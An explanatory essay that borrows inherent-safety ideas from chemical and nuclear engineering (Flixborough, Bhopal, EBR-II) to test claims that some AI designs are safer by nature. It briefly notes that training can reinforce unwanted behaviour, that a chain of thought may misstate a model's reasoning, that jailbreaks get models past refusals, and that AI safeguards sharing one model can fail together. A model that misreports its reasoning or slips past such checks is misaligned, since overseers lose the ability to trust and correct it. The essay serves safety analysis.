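# Testing claims that some AI architectures are inherently safer

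## Hazard, risk and the idea of inherent safety

Inherent safety is the engineering principle of removing or reducing a hazard in a plant or product before adding equipment to control it. The idea comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s, and designers of nuclear plants use it too. Some researchers and developers now claim that certain kinds of AI system are similarly safer because of their basic design, whatever monitoring or rules people add later. Chemical engineers have spent almost fifty years learning when such claims hold. They learned to ask whether a design removes a hazard, contains it or moves it somewhere else, and the same question applies to AI designs.

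### Flixborough and Kletz's lecture

On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough. It killed 28 people and injured 36 others on the site, and damaged 1,821 houses, according to the official court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975). The works, owned by Nypro, made the raw material for a type of nylon. In one step, air reacted with hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors.

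In March 1974 staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bent 20-inch pipe between two flexible joints. Their only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether the joints could withstand the sideways forces the bend created. Two months later the assembly gave way. Cyclohexane at 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure escaped, formed a vapour cloud and exploded.

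The court blamed the pipe. It described the plant as well designed and found nothing to suggest that the original design carried an unacceptable risk. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, thought the court had missed the most important lesson. C&I's *Safety first* (2016) reports that his reasoning began with the size of the explosion. The plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material, partly because only about 6% of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated. A more efficient reaction would have needed far less liquid, so far less could have leaked.

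These two accounts are compatible, since the pipe explains why the plant leaked that day and the quantity of cyclohexane explains why one leak could flatten the works. Murphy and Ackroyd accept both in *Flixborough 50 Years On*. They call the bypass the principal cause, and add that a smaller stock, a cooler liquid or a more distant control room would have made the consequences much less severe. (Eighteen of the dead were in the control room.) The court also came closer to Kletz's view than his criticism suggests. Among the general lessons in the Department of Employment report, it remarked that spending on "making the original plant safer" might often bring a better return than elaborate safety systems, but it left the industry to pursue that idea.

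In 1977 Kletz gave a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry in Widnes titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published the following year. He challenged the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material and asked whether processes needed such high temperatures and pressures, according to the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). He first called this approach "intrinsically safer", but changed the name to "inherently safer" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for certain equipment.

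Kletz complained that designers had never asked how much material they needed. He asked them to "make a low inventory one of our aims" (quoted in Hendershot, 2012, in *CEP*, a magazine for chemical engineers). He accepted that some processes would need large inventories and that good design and operation could keep them under control.

### Hazard and risk

The argument depends on the distinction between hazard and risk, which everyday speech blurs. A hazard is a property of a system or material that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. Chlorine, for example, is poisonous even inside a sealed cylinder. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, gives the example of water spilled on the floor of a room. A barrier across the entrance lowers the risk of a fall, but the floor is still slippery. At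 Flixborough, the risk varied with the day of the week. The explosion happened on a Saturday, when the main office block was empty, and the same cyclohexane would probably have killed far more people on a weekday.

Deciding what to count as the hazard can be difficult. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the storage of a flammable substance as a hazard, though one could argue that the true hazard lies in the substance's properties. Treating storage as the hazard points to practical measures: store none, store less, or store something safer. AI poses the same difficulty. The hazard might be a system's knowledge of how to make a poison, its ability to order the ingredients, or its connection to the internet. A design can remove one of these without changing the others.

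"Inherently safer" therefore means only that the basic design removes or reduces a named hazard compared with a named alternative.

### Four ways to reduce a hazard

Chemical engineers usually sort inherently safer designs into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives industrial examples of each.

Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous material or energy. A European company used phosgene, a toxic gas, to make fine chemicals, and stored many tons of it between production and use. The company then developed a process that produced phosgene on demand and fed it straight into the next step.

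Substitution means using a less hazardous material or reaction. Manufacturers long made acrylate esters with a reaction that involved acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride, which between them are flammable, toxic and corrosive. Most production now starts from propylene. Propylene is also flammable, so Hendershot calls the newer process inherently safer rather than inherently safe.

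Moderation means using the same material in a milder form or under milder conditions. One plant that needed ammonia for a neutralisation step replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. If the solution leaked, the dangerous cloud would travel as little as a tenth as far downwind, depending on the weather and the details of the leak. The plant still handled ammonia, so a leak could still hurt someone nearby.

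Simplification removes parts and steps where people or equipment could fail. A manufacturer of methyl acetate combined reaction and distillation in a single column, which reduced the major pieces of equipment from ten to three and also eliminated the condensers, pipes and instruments that had served the old equipment. The strategies can overlap. Hendershot presents this case under simplification but labels it an example of moderation.

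### Four classes of protection

Few designs remove every hazard, so engineers also need ways to manage the ones that remain. They distinguish four classes of protection. Hendershot illustrates all four with a rotary lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp, fast-spinning blade.

The inherent solution is to cut the grass without a blade. A string trimmer does this, and Hendershot suggests that sheep or goats do too, though animals bring their own safety problems. A passive safeguard contains the hazard without sensing or doing anything, as the mower's metal deck does by keeping hands and feet away from the blade. An active safeguard must detect a danger and respond to it, as the "dead man" switch does by disengaging the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. Procedural safeguards are rules and practices that people must follow, such as wearing steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

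Inherent and passive measures are usually the most reliable because they have the fewest ways to fail. A switch can stick and a person can forget to wear the shoes, but the deck works without power or attention, and a design with no blade has no blade hazard. This order is a rule of thumb, and Hendershot says it has exceptions.

The National Research Council committee describes a second advantage of inherent measures, which is that they can put an upper bound on the worst case. Suppose, for illustration, that a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 30 people, so the expected toll is 0.003 deaths a year. An automatic valve that stops 99% of leaks cuts the expected toll to 0.00003. Shrinking the tank so that a full leak could kill only three people cuts it to 0.0003, ten times the toll with the valve. But the lower figure depends on the valve stopping 99% of leaks.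 If the valve has jammed unnoticed, the expected toll is back at 0.003 and a leak can still kill 30, whereas a leak from the smaller tank can never kill more than three. An engineer with good evidence about the valve might reasonably prefer it, and one with poor evidence should prefer the smaller tank, though most plants would use both.

A passive safeguard falls short of an inherent one because it can be lost. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* gives the example of fire insulation. Insulation protects equipment without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn has no such weakness. Some cases are harder to classify. If a vessel can withstand more than the highest pressure a runaway reaction can reach, some engineers call the design inherently safer, while others call it passive because the pressure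 still occurs. Hendershot argued in a 2012 article that the name does not matter if the design is appropriate. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a vessel, but the name matters more when somebody uses it to argue that a system needs less supervision.

Removing one hazard can also create another. Supercritical carbon dioxide, a highly compressed form of the gas, can replace a flammable and toxic solvent, but it requires high pressure, which is itself a hazard. Hazard transfer means reducing one hazard in a way that creates or increases another, or that endangers other people.

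### The parts of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends borrowing from safety and reliability engineering, which it describes as particularly relevant to general-purpose AI. Applying these ideas requires knowing what each part of an AI system does.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that has learned to continue text. During training, a program gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. After many repetitions, the network can write fluently and has absorbed much of what its training text contained. Developers then usually train it further. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of good answers to questions. In reinforcement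 learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including behaviour the developers did not want.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may look like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate.

On its own, a model only produces text. A tool, such as a web browser or a command line, lets it act or fetch information. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. For example, when a user asks for help repairing a faulty program, the scaffold passes the request to the model, which writes a command to run the program. The scaffold executes the command, adds the resulting error message to the text and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model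 reports that the fault is gone. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal in this way. A language agent is an agent that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as text.

The classes of protection carry over to AI fairly well. A program that reads an agent's commands and blocks dangerous ones is an active safeguard. A company rule that an employee must approve every purchase is a procedural one, and a computer with no network hardware is a passive barrier. The four strategies are harder to apply. An engineer can weigh cyclohexane, but nobody has an equally good measure of a model's dangerous abilities.

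Dobbe (2022) objects to this whole approach in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing from the field of system safety that technical choices about a model or algorithm can never make an AI system safe by themselves, because safety is a property of the technology, users and institutions together. This view rules out any claim that a model is safe in every setting. It still allows the narrower claim that one design lacks a hazard that another has, provided that the claim covers the scaffold and tools as well as the model.

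Hendershot points out that refiners cannot design out petrol's flammability, because the property that makes it dangerous also makes it useful. The same may be true of much of what people want from AI. Skill at finding security flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them, so a design that leaves the skill out gives up both uses.

Advocates have nevertheless argued that six kinds of design are safer by their nature:

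- Language agents keep their goals and plans in ordinary words, so a person should be able to read what the agent intends and correct it.
- A model without tools has no direct means of acting on the world, and can affect it only through what people do with its answers.
- Some researchers propose pure predictors, which would estimate what is true or likely without having any goal of their own to pursue.
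- Narrow systems do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and leave out the general abilities that a system would need to cause trouble elsewhere.
- Developers can remove dangerous material, on biological weapons for example, from the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- The last kind builds safety rules into the structure of the system itself, with the aim that no amount of training or persuasion can lead the system to break them.

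## Stating a safety claim so that it can be tested

A developer could defend any of these six claims by choosing a convenient hazard to discuss or a convenient rival for comparison. Nuclear and chemical engineers had the same problem with the word "inherent", so they wrote definitions. Seven questions drawn from their documents can be used to test a design, whether it is a reactor or a language model.

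### "Inherently safe" in the nuclear industry

By the late 1980s reactor designers were describing new plants as inherently safe, passively safe or even "walkaway safe", often without defining the terms and sometimes in contradictory ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a meeting in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to discuss the vocabulary. After three years of drafting and comment, it published *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The drafters knew that such terms could mislead the public, so they wanted each definition to match what an ordinary person would take the term to mean.

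On that reading, "inherently safe" is the very strong claim that the basic choice of materials and design has eliminated a hazard, so that no later event inside or outside the plant can turn that hazard into harm. The IAEA's example is a plant that contains no combustible materials, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else happens during an accident. The agency called this kind of safety deterministic. There is no probability of fire to estimate, whereas sprinklers only make a serious fire less probable, by an amount engineers can dispute.

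A power reactor has several hazards. Its fuel accumulates radioactive fission products, which go on producing heat after the reactor shuts down. It also has "excess reactivity", a reserve capacity for chain reaction that can cause a sudden surge in power. High temperatures, high pressures and energetic chemical reactions can also release energy. A designer would have to eliminate all these hazards to make the plant inherently safe. The IAEA thought this impossible for reactors of a practical size, so it advised against calling a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification. A designer could still call a reactor inherently safe with respect to one hazard if the design had eliminated it.

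### "Inherently safer" in the chemical industry

Chemical engineers settled on the weaker term "inherently safer", which they could use more often. In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security, which feared terrorist attacks on chemical sites, asked an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), for a scientific definition. According to the National Research Council's summary, inherently safer technology permanently eliminates or reduces hazards, and the term is always relative. Anyone who uses it must specify the technology used for comparison, the hazards, where they are, and who could be hurt. Sandia National Laboratories (2012) gives a fuller version in course slides, including a warning that an inherently safer technology "may not be safe enough to meet societal expectations".

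A smaller chemical tank is inherently safer than a large one under the CCPS definition, but it is not inherently safe under the IAEA's, because some of the chemical is still there. This difference does little harm as long as people keep the two terms distinct and say "inherently safe against fire" only when nothing can burn. "Inherently safer" suits AI better because few AI designs eliminate a hazard outright, but it is also easier to misuse, since almost any design looks good compared with a bad enough alternative.

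### The seven questions

1. What is the hazard?
2. What is the alternative, and does it do the same job?
3. How does the design act on the hazard? Is the measure inherent, passive, active or procedural?
4. What changes would bring the hazard back, and who could make them?
5. Does the design create or increase another hazard, or move one to other people?
6. If every other safeguard failed, how bad could the worst case be?
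7. Would the same reasoning have approved a system that later failed?

Both definitions require the speaker to name a hazard, and it has to be specific enough to test. For example, an engineer can check whether an AI system can send a patient's records outside the hospital, but "someone could misuse it" is too vague to test.

The CCPS definition requires a comparison, which is fair only if both designs do the same job. Sandia's course has students compare flying across a country with driving. An airliner's hazards include an altitude of 10.3 km, a speed of 970 km/h and tanks full of fuel. A car lacks the altitude and most of the speed, so it is inherently safer in those respects, yet driving kills more people per kilometre. The slides warn that inherently safer does not necessarily mean lower risk. Staying at home is safer than either, but it is not a fair alternative because the traveller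 does not reach the other city. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about AI. The systems of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build only those would fail because people want what more capable systems can do.

**The class of protection** depends on how a measure works, and its location in the system can be misleading. Sandia's slides list "less material stored" among the ways to minimise a hazard, but mark it as requiring administrative control. Keeping a large tank half empty depends on operators following a rule, whereas a smaller tank physically limits how much can be stored. AI developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are an active safeguard because they work only if the model recognises the request as dangerous. They can look inherent because the training changes the model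 itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should justify claims that their models are safe, puts hazard elimination first and acknowledges that training of this kind leaves a risk of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its refusals.

The general safety standard for machinery, ISO 12100, has a similar order of preference. Engineers must try inherently safe design first, then protective devices, then warnings to the user. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes this order and explains why the first step is unpopular for autonomous machines. Limiting the speed and force of a robot's gripper makes any collision milder, but it slows the robot even when nobody is near. A device that slows the gripper only when a person approaches preserves performance, but safety then depends on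 the device.

**Permanence.** An earlier CCPS definition, from 2008, required the reduction in hazard to be "permanent and inseparable". Hendershot's version, in *CEP*, is that nobody can defeat the reduction without changing the process. No design meets this condition literally, since an owner can always rebuild the plant, so it is more useful to list the changes that would restore the hazard, what each would cost and who could make it. Operators can refill a half-empty tank in an afternoon, but replacing a small tank with a large one takes money, approval and construction work. Software is much easier to alter than steel equipment, and for a language model the list might include a changed setting, a tool that a customer adds, fine-tuning by anyone with a copy of the model, and complete retraining by the developer. A protection that a customer can undo by editing a settings file fails the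 condition, even if the developer firmly intends to keep it.

**Hazard transfer.** The CCPS definition also covers the transfer of risk from one population to another. A company can eliminate a dangerous process from its site by paying an outside manufacturer to run it, as Sandia's slides point out, but the manufacturer's workers and neighbours then live with the danger. Replacing one large gas cylinder with many small ones means that each holds less gas, but workers connect and disconnect cylinders more often, which creates more chances for a leak. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a transfer of responsibility in AI. A medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job it was to catch the chatbot's errors.

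The National Research Council's worst case for a chemical plant is that the entire stock escapes in the worst possible weather. An AI equivalent might be that the monitor is off, the staff have ignored their instructions and the user is hostile. If the system could then do as much damage as the architecture it is being compared with, its design has at best made that damage less likely.

The IAEA checked its own definitions with what it called the **sanity test**. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, and one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. The drafters decided that no acceptable definition could allow anyone to call either plant inherently safe on the information available before its accident. They limited the information because anyone can reject a plant after its accident. The test works equally well on arguments. People could have used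 the argument "It has passed every test so far" to approve many systems shortly before they failed, so a developer who relies on it needs some further reason.

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

The case for removing a hazard instead of adding safeguards rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a dangerous request to an AI system succeeds only if three safeguards all miss it, and each misses one such request in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all three miss a request is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

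Now suppose that all three safeguards rely on the same underlying model, and that it cannot recognise one dangerous request in 1,000 because of the way the user has phrased it. Each safeguard still misses one in 100 overall, so separate tests of the three would give the same results as before. But all three now fail together about once in 1,000 requests, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested. The shared cause needs to account for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures to have this effect:

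| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause | Chance that all three fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the requests that defeat the first three would defeat it as well.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheaper techniques train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the judgements of a weaker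 supervisor. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could defeat all three. One of these conditions is that checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, which would undermine every kind of rating. They describe the analysis as exploratory. It gives good reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently, but a developer cannot use it to determine which row of the table applies.

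Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, found in 1986 that separately written programs did not fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. For example, to be 95% confident that a set of safeguards fails less than once in a million demands, testers would need about three million demands in a row without a failure, and those demands would have to resemble the ones the system meets in use.

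Nuclear analysts estimate how often a single cause disables several components from a database of such failures at commercial plants, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission helps to maintain. AI safeguards have a much shorter operating history, and an estimate for one model may not hold for its successor.

Safeguards that are themselves AI models may also have high failure rates. The usual target for the most demanding class of safety function is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that models for common classification tasks generally made between one error in 10 and one in 1,000. Newer models do better on many tasks, but a developer would still have to show that its safeguard has a lower failure rate.

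Removing the hazard avoids this calculation. An AI system with no access to patients' records cannot leak them, even if all its safeguards fail. The remaining uncertainty is whether somebody will later connect it to the records, which is why the question about permanence matters so much.

### Are interpretable models inherently safer?

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) looked for machine learning equivalents of four engineering safety strategies. The first was inherently safe design, which they illustrated with an airship that contains no hydrogen. They proposed two ways to apply it to machine learning: using models that people can interpret, and excluding inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome.

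The hazard here is that a model may learn a quirk of its training data. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which machines will break down, but the clerks at one factory seldom record breakdowns. The model will learn to rate that factory's machines as unusually reliable. If the model is a short scoring formula, an engineer can see that the factory's name lowers the score and can delete that term. In a large neural network, the same pattern may be spread across thousands of numbers, and people may not notice it until a machine fails.

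The proposal has a named hazard and a fair alternative, a complex model that makes the same prediction, but the class of protection is a problem. A readable formula can contain the same quirk as a neural network. Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote that people avoid the harm by examining the model and excluding the quirks they find. If nobody looks, the formula keeps making bad predictions about that factory, and the worst case is no better than before. Interpretability therefore supports a procedural safeguard, which is valuable but depends on somebody inspecting the model and knowing what to look for.

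Excluding an input is more plausibly an inherent safeguard. A model that never receives the factory's name cannot use it, whether or not anyone inspects the model. But the protection covers only that input, and a serial number might reveal the factory just as well. It also lasts only until someone retrains the model with the name included, which the company's own data team could do quickly. There may also be a hazard transfer. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that either restriction can reduce accuracy, so a simpler model might miss breakdowns that a complex one would have predicted.

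A safety claim can be checked against a case that Kroll and colleagues describe. A US health-care model selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly concerned about bias. A readable formula based on the same costs would have had the same fault. An inspector could have understood every term and still approved it, because the mistake was in the choice of what to predict.

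Varshney and Alemzadeh denied that explaining a complex model after training counts as inherently safe design, because the explanation is separate from the rule the model uses to make predictions. This distinction holds up well, since an inspector who has a readable formula is looking at the rule itself.

### The objection from system safety

Dobbe objected in 2022 that no model is safe by itself, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied software accidents for decades. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies this objection to the *International AI Safety Report*, arguing that it mistakes the reliability of a model for the safety of a system.

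Reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable component can do serious harm, as when a facial recognition system accurately identifies people for someone who wants to persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but new measurements correct them and pilots know how to respond to a sudden change.

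*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll and colleagues, July 2026) criticises AI developers for treating benchmark scores as evidence of safety and relying on filters and guard models for the rest. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) It also criticises organisations that multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the result because it is so low. One of its examples is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The system differed in the new aircraft in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

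The seven questions answer part of this objection. They require a claim to name the particular job the system will do, so evidence from a tanker would not settle a claim about an airliner. The question about permanence covers customers, managers and anyone else who can alter the system, and the question about hazard transfer covers people who never use it.

The first question also works with Leveson's broader definition of a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions. Dobbe's 2022 chapter applies this definition to software that predicts where crime will occur. If the hazard is discriminatory policing, removing a measured bias from the model does not eliminate it, because officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed, and those arrests may become training data for the next version.

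But the questions cover only hazards that someone has already thought of, so an analyst may miss accidents caused by interactions between components that each work correctly. Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to finding these. Analysts map which people and devices control each part of a system, then ask how each control action could cause harm if it were wrong, missing, badly timed or too long. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes recent attempts to use STPA on advanced AI. One requirement in its worked example is that safeguards always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and that the system detects any mismatch. An analyst could use STPA to find the hazards and then put the seven questions to each proposed design.

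These critics do not reject inherent safety. Kroll and colleagues write that designing a system without points of hazard is better than controlling the risk, and that AI research pays too little attention to this approach. Dobbe suggests that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be a less complex model or another solution instead of general-purpose AI. That is also a claim that one design is safer than another, so its supporters would need to say which hazard the simpler system lacks and whether it can still do the job.

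## Inherently safer designs that held and that failed in industry

In two tests on 3 April 1986, the staff of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small power reactor in Idaho, cut off its cooling while it was running at full power. In such an emergency a reactor normally depends on a scram, an automatic shutdown in which instruments detect the fault and control rods drop into the core to stop the chain reaction. Both times EBR-II shut itself down without a scram and without damage.

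### How EBR-II shut itself down

EBR-II's core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, which pumps pushed through the core to carry away heat. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes the first test. Staff bypassed the automatic shutdowns that respond to a loss of flow and switched off the pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. As the flow fell, the sodium in the core grew hotter and the core's materials expanded. The expansion let more of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction escape, so the power fell.

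In the second test the pumps kept running, but staff stopped the separate loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam generator. The sodium entering the core became warmer, with the same effect. A core's tendency to speed up its chain reaction is called reactivity, and physicists measure it in units called dollars. When EBR-II's power drops from full to zero, the cooling fuel adds back 0.30 dollars, which would push the power up again. Each degree Celsius of warming in the sodium entering the core removes about 0.0072 dollars. The sodium therefore has to warm by 0.30 ÷ 0.0072, or about 42°C, to shut the reactor down.

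Planchon and colleagues concluded that such a plant can be inherently safe "for severe undercooling accidents", but the tests did not cover accidents that begin with too much power. If a control rod had moved out of the core during the first test, the extra reactivity could easily have overwhelmed the effect of expansion, so staff disconnected the rod motors beforehand. According to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*, work on surviving accidents of that kind was still under way after the tests. Other hazards also remained, because the core held radioactive fission products and hot sodium burns in air.

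Even for undercooling, the protection depended on metal fuel and on pumps that stopped slowly. Metal fuel conducts heat well and so runs fairly cool. Oxide fuel runs hotter and gives back more reactivity as it cools, so a reactor that uses it responds much less favourably. Allowing for uncertainty, the team predicted that the fuel's metal casing would peak at 672°C if the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, and at 802°C if they took 95. The usual limit for a foreseeable fault was 715°C, so the team first had to show that the fuel could survive a short time above it. Even the 95-second stop required new controllers, which kept the pumps connected to their spinning generators. A later change to the pumps could therefore weaken the protection even if the core stayed the same.

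Unusually good evidence supports the claim. The team ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7% of full power, and compared each result with a prediction before moving to a harder test. They also installed special systems that could stop the reactor at any time, but Argonne National Laboratory reports that the team did not need them.

### Substitutes that brought new hazards

Many inherently safer designs replace a dangerous material, but the replacement may be dangerous in a way that nobody has checked. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or light hydrocarbons, which between them are toxic, corrosive and flammable. Hendershot recounts that manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s to eliminate these hazards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground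 from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, a flammable hydrocarbon like those that CFCs replaced, but need as little as 120 grams of it.

The original safety claim for CFCs was correct about the hazards it covered, since a leaking refrigerator no longer poisoned or burned the people in the kitchen. Reviewers in the 1930s could hardly have found the hazard to the ozone layer, because scientists did not work out the relevant chemistry until decades later.

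Ordinary animal tests could have revealed the danger of a solvent substitution that went wrong at a fabric factory in Ohio. *The Enlarging View of Hexacarbon Neurotoxicity*, by Spencer, Schaumburg and colleagues, describes how the factory replaced methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent in its printing inks, with methyl n-butyl ketone to comply with new air pollution rules. It began the change in August 1972 and finished in January 1973. The two molecules consist of the same atoms, but the carbon atoms in the new solvent form a straight chain, and the body turns this solvent into a compound that damages nerves.

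In August 1973 doctors found severe nerve damage in a 22-year-old man who worked in the print department. Investigators examined 1,157 workers and found 86 with nerve damage from a toxic substance. The factory used 275 chemicals, but the new solvent, methyl n-butyl ketone, was the only major change to the process in seven years, and a similar plant that did not use it had no cases. Workers had washed their hands in the solvent and eaten meals beside the machines. Later experiments confirmed that it damages the nerves of animals and that another solvent in the same inks speeds up the damage, so a test of the new solvent alone would have underestimated the danger.

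The factory had made the change for cleaner air and had not claimed that it would be safer for workers. New hazards often enter this way, because people check a substitute against the problem they are trying to solve.

Factories that degrease metal have repeatedly replaced one hazardous solvent with another. Trichloroethylene is hard to ignite, which made it attractive for cleaning machine parts, but it causes cancer. Many factories switched to 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damages the ozone layer. When governments restricted that too, some switched to 1-bromopropane, which damages nerves. All three are halogenated solvents, meaning their molecules contain chlorine or a similar element, so each replacement was chemically similar to the solvent it replaced.

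Sometimes a hazardous material, such as petrol, has no substitute because the property that makes it dangerous also makes it useful. Designers can then only store less of it or contain it better.

### Smaller equipment and faster accidents

Minimising the amount of hazardous material in a plant makes the worst possible accident less severe, but may make it more likely. Hendershot's *A New Spin on Safety* compares two reactors for a nitration reaction, one of 20 cubic metres that processes a batch at a time and one of half a cubic metre that runs continuously. The smaller reactor holds a fortieth of the volume, so far less material can burn or explode. But conditions in a small vessel change quickly. If the supply of the organic ingredient failed while nitric acid kept flowing in, the mixture could become unstable enough to detonate within about three minutes.

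A smaller storage tank raises a similar problem outside the plant. If the plant uses as much of the chemical as before, it needs more deliveries. These may come by truck instead of rail, which adds even more trips because a rail car holds about ten times as much as a truck. A truck can leak anywhere along its route, often far from people who know how to deal with the chemical. Whether the total risk rises depends on the route, so a company can't show that it has reduced the total risk by reporting only the size of its tank.

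### Methyl isocyanate before and after Bhopal

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a volatile, highly toxic liquid used to make a family of insecticides. It is useful to manufacturers because it reacts readily with other chemicals, but it also reacts with water and gives off heat.

From 1961 to 1977, Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, made the insecticide carbaryl without methyl isocyanate (MIC). In 1978 the plant switched to a process that used MIC. According to the National Research Council, the old process was highly corrosive, wasted more of the main ingredient and created a lot of pollution when new federal laws required cleaner air and water. The new process raised the yield from 86% to 92%. Carbaryl production became the plant's largest use of MIC, and the maximum stock of MIC eventually reached 1 million pounds, about 450 tonnes.

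The older route was also dangerous because it used phosgene, another toxic gas, and the committee does not suggest that Union Carbide had chosen it to avoid MIC. The site was also already making MIC for other customers. But carbaryl had been made without MIC for 17 years, and an ordinary business decision about yield and waste was enough to introduce it.

Union Carbide also built an MIC unit in Bhopal, India, which started up in 1980. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank and reacted with the MIC inside, and more than 40 tons of MIC escaped over the city. The National Research Council reports that more than 3,000 people nearby died almost immediately and that between 100,000 and 200,000 others later died or suffered illness or injury, though its summary puts the deaths at close to 3,800. The plant had active safeguards, but managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration,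 and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. The plant made MIC only as an intermediate, to be turned into another chemical, so storing a large stock of it was convenient but not necessary.

DuPont showed that MIC did not need to be stored in bulk. It had been buying MIC from Institute for a plant in Texas until transport restrictions after Bhopal cut off its supply. DuPont then developed a process that makes MIC as a gas and uses it almost at once, with only a few pounds present at a time. The plant still handles a deadly chemical, but it holds far less of it than the Bhopal tank did, which makes this a clear success for minimising.

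Another customer, FMC, instead built its own pesticide units at Institute in 1986, as the National Research Council records. FMC's MIC shipments no longer passed people along the shipping routes, but people near Institute had two more units using MIC. This transferred the hazard, though it may have reduced the total risk, because a fixed plant has leak detectors and trained crews that a road does not.

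The Institute plant kept its MIC stock and added safeguards. Union Carbide spent $5 million on safety equipment for the MIC unit in the months after Bhopal. In August 1985 the plant leaked 4,000 pounds of two other chemicals, and 136 people went to hospital. Later owners looked for ways to store less MIC. Between 1989 and 1991 Rhône-Poulenc, a French company, considered giving each pesticide line its own small MIC generator. Each stock would have been smaller, but an accident could have happened in four places instead of one, and the company kept the existing arrangement. With a smaller central stock, the plant would have had to stop and restart its processes more often, which is when accidents are most likely.

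By 2008 the German company Bayer CropScience owned the plant, which stored up to 200,000 pounds of MIC, or about ten days' normal supply. On 28 August, during the start-up of a pesticide unit, a pressurised vessel exploded and killed two employees. An above-ground tank containing 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet away. A steel mat around the tank, a passive safeguard, protected it from flying debris. However, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the vessel itself might have torn open the tank's vent pipe if it had flown in that direction.

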